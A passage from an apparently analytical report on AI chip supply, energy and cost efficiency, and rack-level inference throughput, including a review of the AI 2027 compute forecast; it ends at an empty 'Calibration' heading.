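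Chip designers are also considering less memory per chip. Stacks with 8 layers of DRAM instead of 12 would let the same supply of DRAM dies fill 1.5 times as many stacks. TrendForce expects designers to look at this option first in 2027, although each gigabyte would cost 10% to 20% more, according to 박 (2026), *내년 HBM 평균가격 121% 뛴다…GPU 업계 '12단→8단' 검토*. Instances with long contexts would gain least, because total memory capacity would stay the same.

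Memory makers expect the shortage to last. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, predicted that supply would be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026). SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, expects shortages through 2030. Both companies benefit from such predictions, because customers who expect a shortage are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. But customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, which suggests they expect a long shortage too.

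### Pressure on 3 nm wafers

Logic wafers are becoming a tighter limit on production as AI chips move to 3 nm, the process Nvidia chose for Rubin. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm capacity was in short supply in September 2026, along with CoWoS packaging. Nvidia and Apple had most of that capacity, and Amazon had recently secured more at 3 nm for its own chips.

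The 3 nm process accounted for 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 25% in the first. If wafers made up about 85% of the company's revenue, as they did in late 2025, 3 nm wafers brought in roughly $13 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Higher prices may explain part of the increase.

TSMC is converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm and building new 3 nm chip factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. One in Tainan should start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another there a year later, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC also expects its 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, which could free some 3 nm capacity as phone makers move to 2 nm.

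TSMC has kept its 2026 capital spending budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). 张 (2026) reports in *台积电法说会* that Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion for 2027 and UBS expects $90 billion. Most of this money goes to logic. Packaging, testing and other items together receive 10% to 20% of the 2026 budget.

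### How long expansion takes

Packaging capacity is the quickest to expand. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). Deliveries have slowed as orders have grown. By July 2026, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much equipment as it had originally estimated.

Building a fab for an existing process takes longer. In October 2026, TSMC announced the second of the Tainan fabs, with production planned for the first half of 2028. That is at least 15 months after the announcement, and TSMC may have started preparing well before it. According to TSMC, it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume. More spending can't shorten that time by much, so the processes that will supply most AI chips in 2030 are already in production or development.

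Memory makers can convert an existing DRAM line to HBM, but this takes capacity from other memory. A new line needs a building and lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The most advanced of these use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. In July 2026, ASML announced plans to expand its EUV capacity for 2028, so a memory maker that wants more machines than ASML can now build may have to wait about two years. Mehrotra's forecast for 2028 also suggests the lines under construction won't end the shortage soon.

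Suppliers have a reason to build less than their customers ask for, since an idle fab is expensive. Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because the customers are all planning aggressively. TSMC discounts their forecasts and checks the progress of their data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

### Testing the AI 2027 forecast

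*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) is the chip supply forecast that accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected chip production to grow by a factor of 1.65 a year and computing power per unit of chip area by a factor of 1.35, for combined growth of about 2.2 times a year. He expected the world's stock to reach 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

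Dean based the production rate on packaging and memory, expecting the raw capacity for each to double every year, then dividing by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

| | Dean's forecast | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2024 (million H100e) | 8.5 | about 7 |
| Capacity added in 2025 (million H100e) | 11 | about 13 |
| Stock at end of 2025 (million H100e) | 18 | 20 sold, about 16 running |
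| Growth in silicon used, 2024 to 2025 | 1.6 times | about 2.2 times |
| Growth in computing per unit of silicon | 1.4 times | about 1.25 times |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close, partly because he overestimated the starting stock and underestimated its growth, and these errors cancelled out. The industry also used more silicon than he expected, while computing power per unit of silicon rose less than he expected. Multiplying Epoch AI's figures for wafer supply by the AI designers' share gives an estimate of about 180,000 wafers in 2024 and 380,000 in 2025. Some of the 2025 wafers went into chips that were still unsold at the end of the year, so the improvement per wafer was probably somewhat larger than 1.25 times.

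The two sources define an H100e differently. Dean uses total processing performance, a measure from American export rules that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, at whichever precision gives the highest score. Epoch AI always uses 8-bit operations. A chip that runs 16-bit operations as fast as 8-bit ones counts for twice as much in Dean's figures as in Epoch AI's. Dean also leaves out weak chips such as the H20, but these add only about 0.2 million H100e to Epoch AI's total. The difference in definitions could easily be larger than the gap between 18 and 20 million, so the comparison can't show that the forecast was slightly too low.

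The published growth rates imply that companies had bought about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, three months before Dean expected the stock to reach that level. If installation takes a quarter, the running stock is almost exactly on his schedule. To reach the forecast of 100 million at the end of 2027, the stock would have to grow by a factor of 2.5 that year, which is about the recent rate.

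Dean was right that packaging and memory would limit production in 2025. He also thought wafers were very unlikely to limit it before 2028, but that looks too optimistic given the shortage at 3 nm. TSMC's managers already called their wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI in January 2026, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. But they were comparing it with electricity, and Epoch AI's data suggest memory was the tighter limit then.

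### Why growth should slow

The number of wafers that go into AI chips can grow in two ways:

growth in AI wafers = growth in total wafer output × growth in AI's share

In 2025, total output at 3 nm and 5 nm grew by a factor of about 1.5, and AI's share of it rose from 7% to 10%, a factor of 1.4, so AI chip output grew by a factor of about 2.2. The share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run AI chip output can grow only as fast as total output, apart from improvements in the chips themselves.

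The table shows what would happen to AI's share if its use of wafers doubled every year from 10% in 2025.

| Growth in total output per year | AI's share in 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 30% | 53% | over 100% |
| 25% | 26% | 41% | over 100% |
| 50% | 18% | 24% | 42% |

Dean assumed that advanced wafer production would grow about 15% a year. The growth of about 50% in 2025 is probably hard to repeat, because some of it may have come from filling idle lines. If production grows closer to 25% a year, AI's use of wafers can't keep doubling until 2030. Its growth would slow before AI used all the advanced wafers, since phones, server processors and networking chips need them too, and their makers would bid more as supply ran short.

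The limit is closer for 3 nm wafers alone. If AI's use of them doubled twice more from its 2025 level, it would reach about 1.5 million wafers in 2027, more than the 1.4 million that all 3 nm lines produced in 2025.

Dean expected chip production to grow by a factor of about 1.25 a year after 2027, down from 1.65. With chip efficiency still improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the computing capacity sold each year would grow by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 2.2. Growth in the total stock of computing capacity would slow more gradually, because it lags behind growth in sales.

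Growth in memory production may slow earlier. A Samsung executive expects HBM to rise from 20% of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027, and some forecasts put it at almost 40% in 2029. The rising share alone would multiply HBM output by about 1.5 in 2027, but only by about 1.15 a year in 2028 and 2029. Faster growth would require making more DRAM.

### Supply forecasts for 2027 to 2030

| Period | Forecast | Source |
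|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 26 million high-end accelerators shipped | DIGITIMES |
| 2027 | CoWoS demand at TSMC of 2.165 million wafers, about 180,000 a month | DIGITIMES |
| 2027 | CoWoS capacity of 227,000 wafers a month | TrendForce |
| 2027 | HBM supply tight all year | TrendForce |
| 2027 and 2028 | Memory much tighter than in 2026 | Mehrotra, Micron |
| 2028 | CoWoS capacity of 260,000 wafers a month | AsiaAI.FYI |
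| After 2027 | Chip production grows about 1.25 times a year | Dean |
| To 2030 | Memory shortage continues | Kwak, SK Hynix |

The packaging forecasts for 2027 are consistent with each other. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 227,000 at the end of 2027, it will average about 180,000, which matches DIGITIMES's figure for demand. The forecast of 26 million accelerators also supports Dean's estimate for 2027. At only 2.5 H100e each, the figure for a B300, they would add 65 million H100e, slightly more than the 60 million Dean expected. DIGITIMES's forecast could prove too high if memory makers can't supply enough HBM for that many chips.

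There is much less evidence for 2028 and later. CoWoS capacity of 260,000 wafers a month would be only 1.15 to 1.3 times the 2027 level. But TSMC could still order more equipment for 2028, and Intel and other companies will add capacity too. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he isn't sure whether it will dip before then. A dip could leave chipmakers with idle capacity and make them more cautious about building the next fabs.

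## Compute per watt and per dollar

Once a chip leaves the factory, someone has to pay for it and supply it with electricity. Two ratios determine how much computing capacity that electricity and money can provide:

capacity that the power allows = available power × capacity per watt

capacity that the money allows = money spent × capacity per dollar

The amount of compute a company can run is limited by how much it can power or how much it can buy, whichever is lower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1 GW of power and $10 billion for chips. If a gigawatt runs 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e) and each costs $15,000, the company can power 1 million H100e but afford only about 670,000. It could therefore run more if the price per H100e fell, but not if chips only used less power.

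Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) estimates that electricity and data-centre rent together usually make up less than 20% of the cost of owning AI chips. A chip that needs 20% more power to produce the same number of tokens therefore costs less than 4% more to own and run. Power limits the number of chips because too little is available where it is needed, even when buyers can easily afford it.

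A company pays for a chip once but has to power it for as long as it runs. A company that is short of power can switch off old chips and use their power for newer ones, so a power shortage could lead companies to retire chips earlier.

### Long-run trends

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started. Epoch AI's hardware dataset, last updated in November 2026, covers more than 180 individual chips.

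| What grew | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per watt, leading supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 1.34 times | 1.25 to 1.43 |
| 16-bit operations per watt, leading chips | up to 2024 | 1.40 times | |
| Performance per dollar, all AI chips sold | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49 times | 1.36 to 1.66 |
| Performance of leading supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.5 times | 2.4 to 2.7 |
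| Power of leading supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 2.0 times | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost of leading supercomputers | 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.8 to 2.1 |

The 1.40 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which appeared before Blackwell chips were in wide use. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* still gives roughly 40%. The lower figure from Pilz and colleagues covers the whole facility, including cooling and networking. They used each system's reported power where they could and otherwise estimated it from the number and type of chips.

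In the supercomputer data, performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year and cost by a factor of 1.9, so a dollar bought roughly 1.3 times as much performance each year. That is close to an older Epoch AI estimate of 30% a year for leading chips. Growth has been faster since 2023, mostly because of the move to Blackwell chips. Average performance per dollar rose 23% in 2024 and 91% in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

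Capacity per dollar also depends on who sells the chip. In late 2025, Google got 5.9 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers got from an H100. Much of that gap comes from profit margins, because Epoch AI compares what Google pays its manufacturing partners with what Nvidia charges its customers. Nvidia could raise its customers' capacity per dollar by cutting prices, but this would not change their capacity per watt.

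### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch, and more of them fit on a die. But chips have improved much faster than smaller transistors alone would explain. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 performed 9.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second, and the Blackwell Ultra of 2025 performs 80 trillion, about 8 times as many. 16-bit performance rose about 130-fold between the two chips, based on Epoch AI data.

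Most of the difference comes from tensor cores, circuits that multiply blocks of numbers at once. They use less energy per multiplication to fetch instructions and move data. The 32-bit figures understate the contribution of smaller transistors because designers used many of the extra transistors for tensor cores.

Lower precision is the second source of gains. A number with fewer bits needs a smaller multiplier circuit and takes less energy to move. An H100 performs about 0.5 quadrillion operations per second in its 19-bit format, 1 quadrillion at 16 bits and 2 quadrillion at 8 bits. Weights stored in fewer bits also take less time to read from memory during decode.

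Nvidia's Rubin can store each weight as a 3-bit code that points to one of eight values in a small table. Each block of 512 weights has its own table, which raises the average to 3.125 bits per weight. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) calculate in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that this would shrink the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3 from about 1,490 GB in a common 4-bit format to 1,094 GB. The weights would then fit on four chips instead of six. Whether the model would remain as accurate depends on how well engineers choose the tables.

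Larger packages raise performance per chip but don't necessarily save energy. A GB200 performs 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100 but uses 1.7 times as much power. Each of its two dies does about 1.26 times the work of an H100 for 14% less power, so performance per watt is about 1.5 times as high. Smaller transistors contributed little to this gain, since both chips are made with the same 5 nm family of manufacturing processes.

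Meta took the opposite approach with MTIA, a small, efficient chip. It delivered up to 2.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, but each chip was less than a fifth as fast as an H100.

Across the leading supercomputers, performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and performance per watt by a factor of 1.34, so the power needed per chip rose by about 20% a year.

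### From the H100 to Rubin

| Chip | Rated power (W) | 8-bit operations (quadrillion per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8-bit operations per watt (trillion per second) | Bandwidth per kilowatt (TB/s) | 8-bit operations per dollar (billion per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 2.0 | 3.35 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 76 |
| B200 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 5.0 | 8 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 135 |
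| GB300 | 1,400 | 5.0 | 8 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 119 |
| Rubin | about 2,000 | 10 or more | 22 | 5 or more | 11 | |

The 8-bit figures up to the GB300 are twice the 16-bit figures in Epoch AI's dataset. The last column uses prices of $26,000 for an H100, about $37,000 for a GB200 and about $42,000 for a GB300, the last two implied by Epoch AI's price-performance data.

The Rubin row is less certain. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin's tensor cores have twice the 8-bit throughput of Blackwell's, which would give 10 quadrillion operations per second if nothing else changed. The power rating is inferred from their cost comparison. At the fastest speed that both systems can serve, Rubin produces 5.4 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300 and about 5 times as many per dollar, while costing 1.5 times as much per hour. These ratios imply that each Rubin chip produces about 7.6 times as many tokens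 as a GB300 chip and uses about 1.4 times as much power.

Recent gains in operations per watt are smaller than the long-run trend. A GB300 performs 26% more 8-bit operations per watt than an H100, although it came out three years later. It performs fewer per watt than a GB200 because Nvidia used the extra power for other things, including faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory.

That 4-bit arithmetic also affects the trend in performance per dollar. For that trend, Epoch AI rates chips by total processing performance, the measure behind Dean's forecast, instead of by 8-bit operations. It credits the GB300 with about 200 times the performance of a P100, which is possible only if it counts the 4-bit operations. By this measure, a dollar buys a third more performance when spent on GB300s instead of GB200s, but it buys 12% fewer 8-bit operations. More than half of chip spending in the last quarter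 of 2025 went to GB300s, so capacity per dollar in H100e was nearly a fifth lower than the published figure for that quarter suggests.

### Chip power and facility power

A chip's rated power covers only the chip and its memory. A data centre also has to power the servers' ordinary processors, network switches, cooling and equipment that converts the voltage. xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis needed about 300 MW for 200,000 Hopper chips in March 2025, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is 1.5 kW per chip, about twice the 700 W rating.

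Engineers describe part of this overhead with a ratio called power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = power entering the facility / power reaching the computing equipment

Modern AI data centres are already close to a PUE of 1.0, at which cooling and voltage conversion would use no power. Pilz and colleagues assumed that improvements in PUE added less than 5% a year to efficiency, so almost all future gains have to come from the computing equipment.

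Published power figures often leave out some of this overhead. The 15 million H100e counted in January 2026 needed more than 10 GW, according to The Decoder. That works out to about 0.7 kW per H100e, roughly the rated power of the chip alone. The data centers as a whole would have drawn considerably more.

AI chips usually draw less than their rated power. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the power draw of several kinds of AI chips running Llama models. During decode, Nvidia's A100 and H100 drew 45% to 60% of their rated power, because their arithmetic units spent much of the time waiting for data from memory. AMD's MI300X and the chips of Cerebras and SambaNova drew 75% to 100%.

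If an H100 accounts for about half of the facility power per chip, this would cut the facility's consumption by a fifth to a quarter during decode. An operator might use the saved power to install more chips, but would need a way to slow some of them when many started prefill or training at once. The measurements don't cover Blackwell chips, which may behave differently.

### Tokens per megawatt

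The most useful efficiency figure for counting instances is tokens per second per megawatt. SemiAnalysis measures throughput in its InferenceX benchmark, formerly InferenceMAX, and divides it by the power of the whole facility. Chen and colleagues estimated that power by adding up the ratings of all the components.

In October 2025, an H100 system running gpt-oss-120B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, produced about 900,000 tokens per second per megawatt, while a B200 system produced 2.8 million. AMD's chips improved by a similar factor, from 750,000 for the MI300X to 2.55 million for the MI355X. These results were for users receiving about 90 tokens per second, so a megawatt could support roughly 10,000 instances generating text at once on H100s, or roughly 30,000 on B200s. The prompts were only about 1,000 tokens long, far shorter than a coding agent's context.

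The B200's threefold gain over the H100 is larger than its 1.6-fold gain in 8-bit operations per watt. Its memory bandwidth per watt rose 1.7-fold, and it can do arithmetic directly on 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't. The B200's advantage grew to sevenfold when each user received about 180 tokens per second.

Rubin's advantage also depends on speed. The cloud company CoreWeave tested an early Rubin rack on DeepSeek R1, a large open model, and Ibarra and colleagues compared its results, which they had not verified, with their own for Blackwell. Up to about 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as a GB300. Its memory bandwidth per watt is also about twice as high, which suggests that bandwidth explains most of the gain. The advantage grew to four times at 200 tokens per second and 5.4 times at 300. But 300 is close to the fastest speed a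 GB300 can reach, so the last figure mostly reflects the older system's limit.

At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about 96,000 tokens per second per megawatt, enough for 320 instances. That is about one hundredth of the number of gpt-oss instances that a megawatt of B200s served. Rubin is a generation newer, but it ran a larger model with longer prompts at a higher speed per user, and together these reduced the number of instances by more than the newer hardware increased it.

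The largest advertised gains need the same caution. NVIDIA claims that Rubin delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents at 160 tokens per second, but SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed those results. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) found that a GB300 system could outperform H100s by up to 65 times at the same precision. Both figures are maximum gains at a chosen speed and wouldn't apply to a fleet serving many users more slowly.

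Better software raises tokens per megawatt without new hardware. Throughput on the B200 doubled at some speeds between October 2025 and February 2026, while the older H200 hardly improved on one widely used software system because it was already close to its theoretical limit. New chips therefore tend to perform worse at launch than a year later.

### From gigawatts to H100e

Power disclosures offer another way to estimate how many chips a company has. The conversion takes two steps:

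number of chips = facility power / facility power per chip

H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

One gigawatt can power about 670,000 H100s at 1.5 kW each. If a GB200 has the same proportion of overhead, it needs about 2.6 kW, so a gigawatt can power 390,000 of them. Each GB200 provides as much compute as 2.5 H100s, so the total is equivalent to about 980,000 H100s.

OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its power over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column below applies the conversion to OpenAI's figures, using H100s for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 value adds the compute from the additional 1.3 GW, assuming it ran GB200s, to Epoch AI's estimate for 2024.

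| End of year | OpenAI's power (GW) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) | H100e per gigawatt | Simple conversion (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 | 130,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 | 1,660,000 |

The simple conversion comes within 5% of Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025. It is too high for 2023, probably because OpenAI still used many A100s, which do less work per watt. The match shows the conversion is reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm the estimates, because Epoch AI also started from the disclosed power. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e.

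OpenAI's power grew by a factor of 9.5 in two years and its computing capacity by a factor of about 17, so its capacity per watt rose by a factor of about 1.8, or 1.33 a year. This almost exactly matches the trend for leading supercomputers, but the estimate is imprecise because the starting power of 0.2 GW is rounded and could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

Figures for the largest data centres lead to a similar estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Those rates imply that capacity per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

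### Power supply

Epoch AI estimated in July 2026 that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's power use. Chip purchases give a rougher but more specific estimate. Companies had bought about 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026, and about 31 million of those were running if chips take three months to install. At OpenAI's ratio of 917,000 H100e per gigawatt, the running chips would need about 34 GW, and all the chips bought would need about 44 GW.

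If quarterly sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, buyers will add roughly 30 million H100e in 2026. These chips would need about 30 GW of new supply, the output of about 30 large nuclear reactors. With capacity per watt growing 1.34 times a year, the power needed for each year's new chips would still grow 1.9 times a year, rather than 2.5.

If utilities and data-centre developers could increase yearly power additions by a factor of only 1.5 a year, the computing capacity added each year could grow by a factor of about 2.0 (1.5 × 1.34) instead of 2.5.

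A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A grid connection of that size often needs new transmission lines and substations, which can take longer to build than the data centre itself. Some developers generate power on site with gas turbines instead, but only a few companies make large turbines, so a rush of orders causes delays there too.

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on the growth of the largest supercomputers, because a single site would eventually need more power than any existing industrial facility. But a company can spread inference over many smaller sites, wherever power is available, because instances on different racks don't need to exchange data constantly. The number of instances therefore depends on the total power across all sites.

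There is little sign that a lack of power kept large numbers of chips idle in 2026. The record for power at a single site was still rising quickly, and shortages of memory and of TSMC's packaging capacity were holding back TSMC's customers. Local power shortages can still delay individual projects, and the margin between available power and what chips need may shrink as chip production grows.

### Spending and finance

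Companies spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, up from $120 billion in 2024 and $39 billion in 2023. These are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates in 2025 dollars, and they leave out servers, networking and buildings. Spending grew by 63% in 2025, so more than half of that year's growth in capacity came from getting more compute per dollar.

If chip spending grew by 63% to 70% a year, it would reach about $320 billion to $330 billion in 2026 and $520 billion to $570 billion in 2027, not counting spending on everything around the chips. In the first quarter of 2026, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4% of American GDP, twice its share before the boom. With GDP at about $31 trillion, that is more than $400 billion a year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

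The largest buyers are running out of cash flow to pay for this. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, which is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs. After that, the group would have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep expanding, and investors and lenders would gain more influence over how fast the companies build.

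Finance probably wasn't the tightest limit in 2026. Epoch AI concluded in an August study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier computing. Chip customers were also accepting higher memory prices and reportedly offering to pay for new production lines, which they would be less likely to do if they lacked money.

This could change quickly, because it depends on investors' expectations. A fall in AI revenue growth could cut orders within months, much faster than a new fab or power station could add capacity. Higher component prices also reduce the compute each dollar buys. At the asking prices for the newest HBM, the memory on a chip like the GB300 would cost about $7,000 more. If Nvidia passed on only that increase, the price of a $42,000 chip would rise by about 16%.

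### Physical limits

Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature in kelvin. The physicist Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961. At room temperature, it is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A GB200 at its rated power and speed uses about 2.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 8-bit operation, or 84 million times as much.

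The real gap is smaller because a single operation erases many bits in its intermediate steps. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, the chip would still use 84,000 times the minimum energy. If efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 each year, closing that gap would take almost 40 years.

Conventional chips will stop improving well before then. Transistors need enough voltage to switch reliably despite heat and manufacturing flaws, and sending data along wires takes energy however small the transistors become. But even if the practical limit were only 100 times today's efficiency, reaching it at the current rate would take about 16 years.

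Designers have much less room left to lower precision. They have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and 4, and Rubin can store weights in about 3. Using a single bit per weight would make the weights only about three times smaller than that.

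## How many instances one rack of chips can serve

The throughput r depends on how fast the chips calculate and move data, and on how much calculation and data movement the model needs per token. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated r for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack whose 72 chips share a fast network and can serve a model as one group. The rack performs 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. It has 13.4 TB of HBM, with a total bandwidth of 576 TB per second.

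Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion weights but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. Most of its layers contain 384 blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through eight of them plus one that all tokens share, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, which describes the nearly identical previous version. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. Epoch AI assumes 8-bit numbers for the KV cache, which then takes up 35 KB per token. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* recommends both precisions.

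Epoch AI guesses that Kimi is significantly smaller than GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model of April 2026. A larger model would produce fewer tokens on the same rack.

### Arithmetic and data movement

Chips can calculate and move data at the same time, so Epoch AI assumes that each stage of inference takes as long as the slower of the two. Suppose the rack serves a batch of B requests, each with n input tokens. During prefill,

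arithmetic time = B × n × (2 × active weights / F4 + attention operations / F8)

data time = (size of the weights + B × n × c) / M

F4 and F8 are the rack's 4-bit and 8-bit operations per second, c is the cache per token and M is the memory bandwidth. The 2 counts one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Attention takes 2 × (key width + value width) × context length × heads × layers operations per token.

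Applying the weights to 8,000 input tokens takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or 512 trillion, operations per request, which the rack completes in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention brings the compute time to about 1 millisecond per request. Reading the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds for the whole batch, and writing each request's 280 MB of cache adds 0.0005 milliseconds.

During decode, the rack generates m output tokens for each request:

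arithmetic time = B × m × (2 × active weights / F4 + attention operations / F8)

data time = m × (size of the weights + B × context length × c) / M

The weights and caches count m times, because the chips read them again for every new token.

| Stage | Arithmetic (ms) | Data movement (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B or 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

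Arithmetic limits prefill because each reading of the weights serves thousands of tokens at once. For 100 requests, the rack calculates for about 100 milliseconds and moves data for less than 1 millisecond. Data movement limits decode. With one request, the arithmetic takes at most half a millisecond, while reading the weights a thousand times takes 868 milliseconds.

Epoch AI gives two values for decode arithmetic, 0.3 and 0.5 milliseconds per request. Data movement is the limit with either value.

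### Batching

A larger batch spreads the 868 milliseconds of weight reading over more requests. The share per request is 8.7 milliseconds in a batch of 100 and 1 millisecond in a batch of 869.

For an ordinary model with short contexts, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, derives the batch size at which arithmetic and weight reading take equally long:

balanced batch = bytes per weight × operations per second / (2 × bytes per second)

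The number of simultaneous requests at which computation takes as long as reading the weights from memory doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more of both. That number is about 300 for an H100 with 8-bit weights and about 310 for the GB200 rack with 4-bit weights.

Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches than dense models. Chips running Kimi read nearly all of its 1 trillion weights at each step but calculate with only 32 billion per token, so the balanced batch is about 31 times as large, or 9,800 requests. Very small batches require reading fewer weights because they leave many experts unused. If tokens choose experts at random, Erdil's formula implies that a step with 10 requests uses about 19% of Kimi's experts, and a step with 100 uses 88%.

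Even with a batch of 9,800 requests, decode at Kimi's usual context lengths would still spend more time reading memory than doing arithmetic, because the time for reading caches also grows with the batch. To keep the arithmetic units busy, the operator has to give them other work.

### Where the crossover comes from

Prefill can supply that work. In a technique called chunked prefill, the chips process pieces of new inputs during the same steps in which they generate tokens for older requests. The total time for a batch is then roughly the larger of all the arithmetic and all the data movement:

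time for the batch = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

For each request, the first expression adds 1 millisecond of prefill arithmetic to 0.5 milliseconds of decode arithmetic. The two expressions are equal when B = 869. Below that value, each added request raises the rack's total output because the requests share each read of the weights. Above it, the arithmetic units are fully occupied, so total output stays the same.

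With 0.3 milliseconds for decode arithmetic, the crossover would be about 1,090 requests instead of 869.

In general,

crossover = time to read the weights / (arithmetic time − data time, both per request)

Longer inputs lower the crossover because arithmetic grows faster than data movement. Going from 8,000 to 25,000 input tokens roughly triples how often the chips apply the weights and how much cache they read. But attention arithmetic grows almost tenfold, because about three times as many tokens each have about three times as much context. Epoch AI puts the crossover at 130 requests for 25,000 input tokens. In the simple formula, that means about 8 milliseconds of arithmetic per request, more than five times as much as with 8,000 tokens.

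The overlap is less complete in practice. Chips can combine prefill and decode when they apply the weights, but attention has to run separately because each request has its own cache. Epoch AI includes this in its final estimates. The effect is small at 8,000 tokens and larger at longer contexts.

### Serving more requests than the crossover

The rack can serve many more requests than the crossover, but each one then gets fewer tokens per second.

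| Requests in the batch | Time for the batch (seconds) | Rack output (tokens per second) | Speed per request (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.3 | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 667,000 | 333 |
| 19,000 | 28.5 | 667,000 | 35 |

These figures come from the simple formula and the chips' rated speeds, so real racks are slower. Epoch AI chose 35 tokens per second as the lowest speed users would accept, after checking how fast companies served Kimi, GPT-5.5 and other models. The 35 tokens per second includes prefill time.

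Erdil advises operators to send requests beyond the balanced batch to another group of chips, because a larger batch delays everyone without lowering the cost per token. This assumes that other chips are available. When every chip is in use, larger batches are the only way to run more instances, and the limit is the slowest speed that users will accept.

### Calibration

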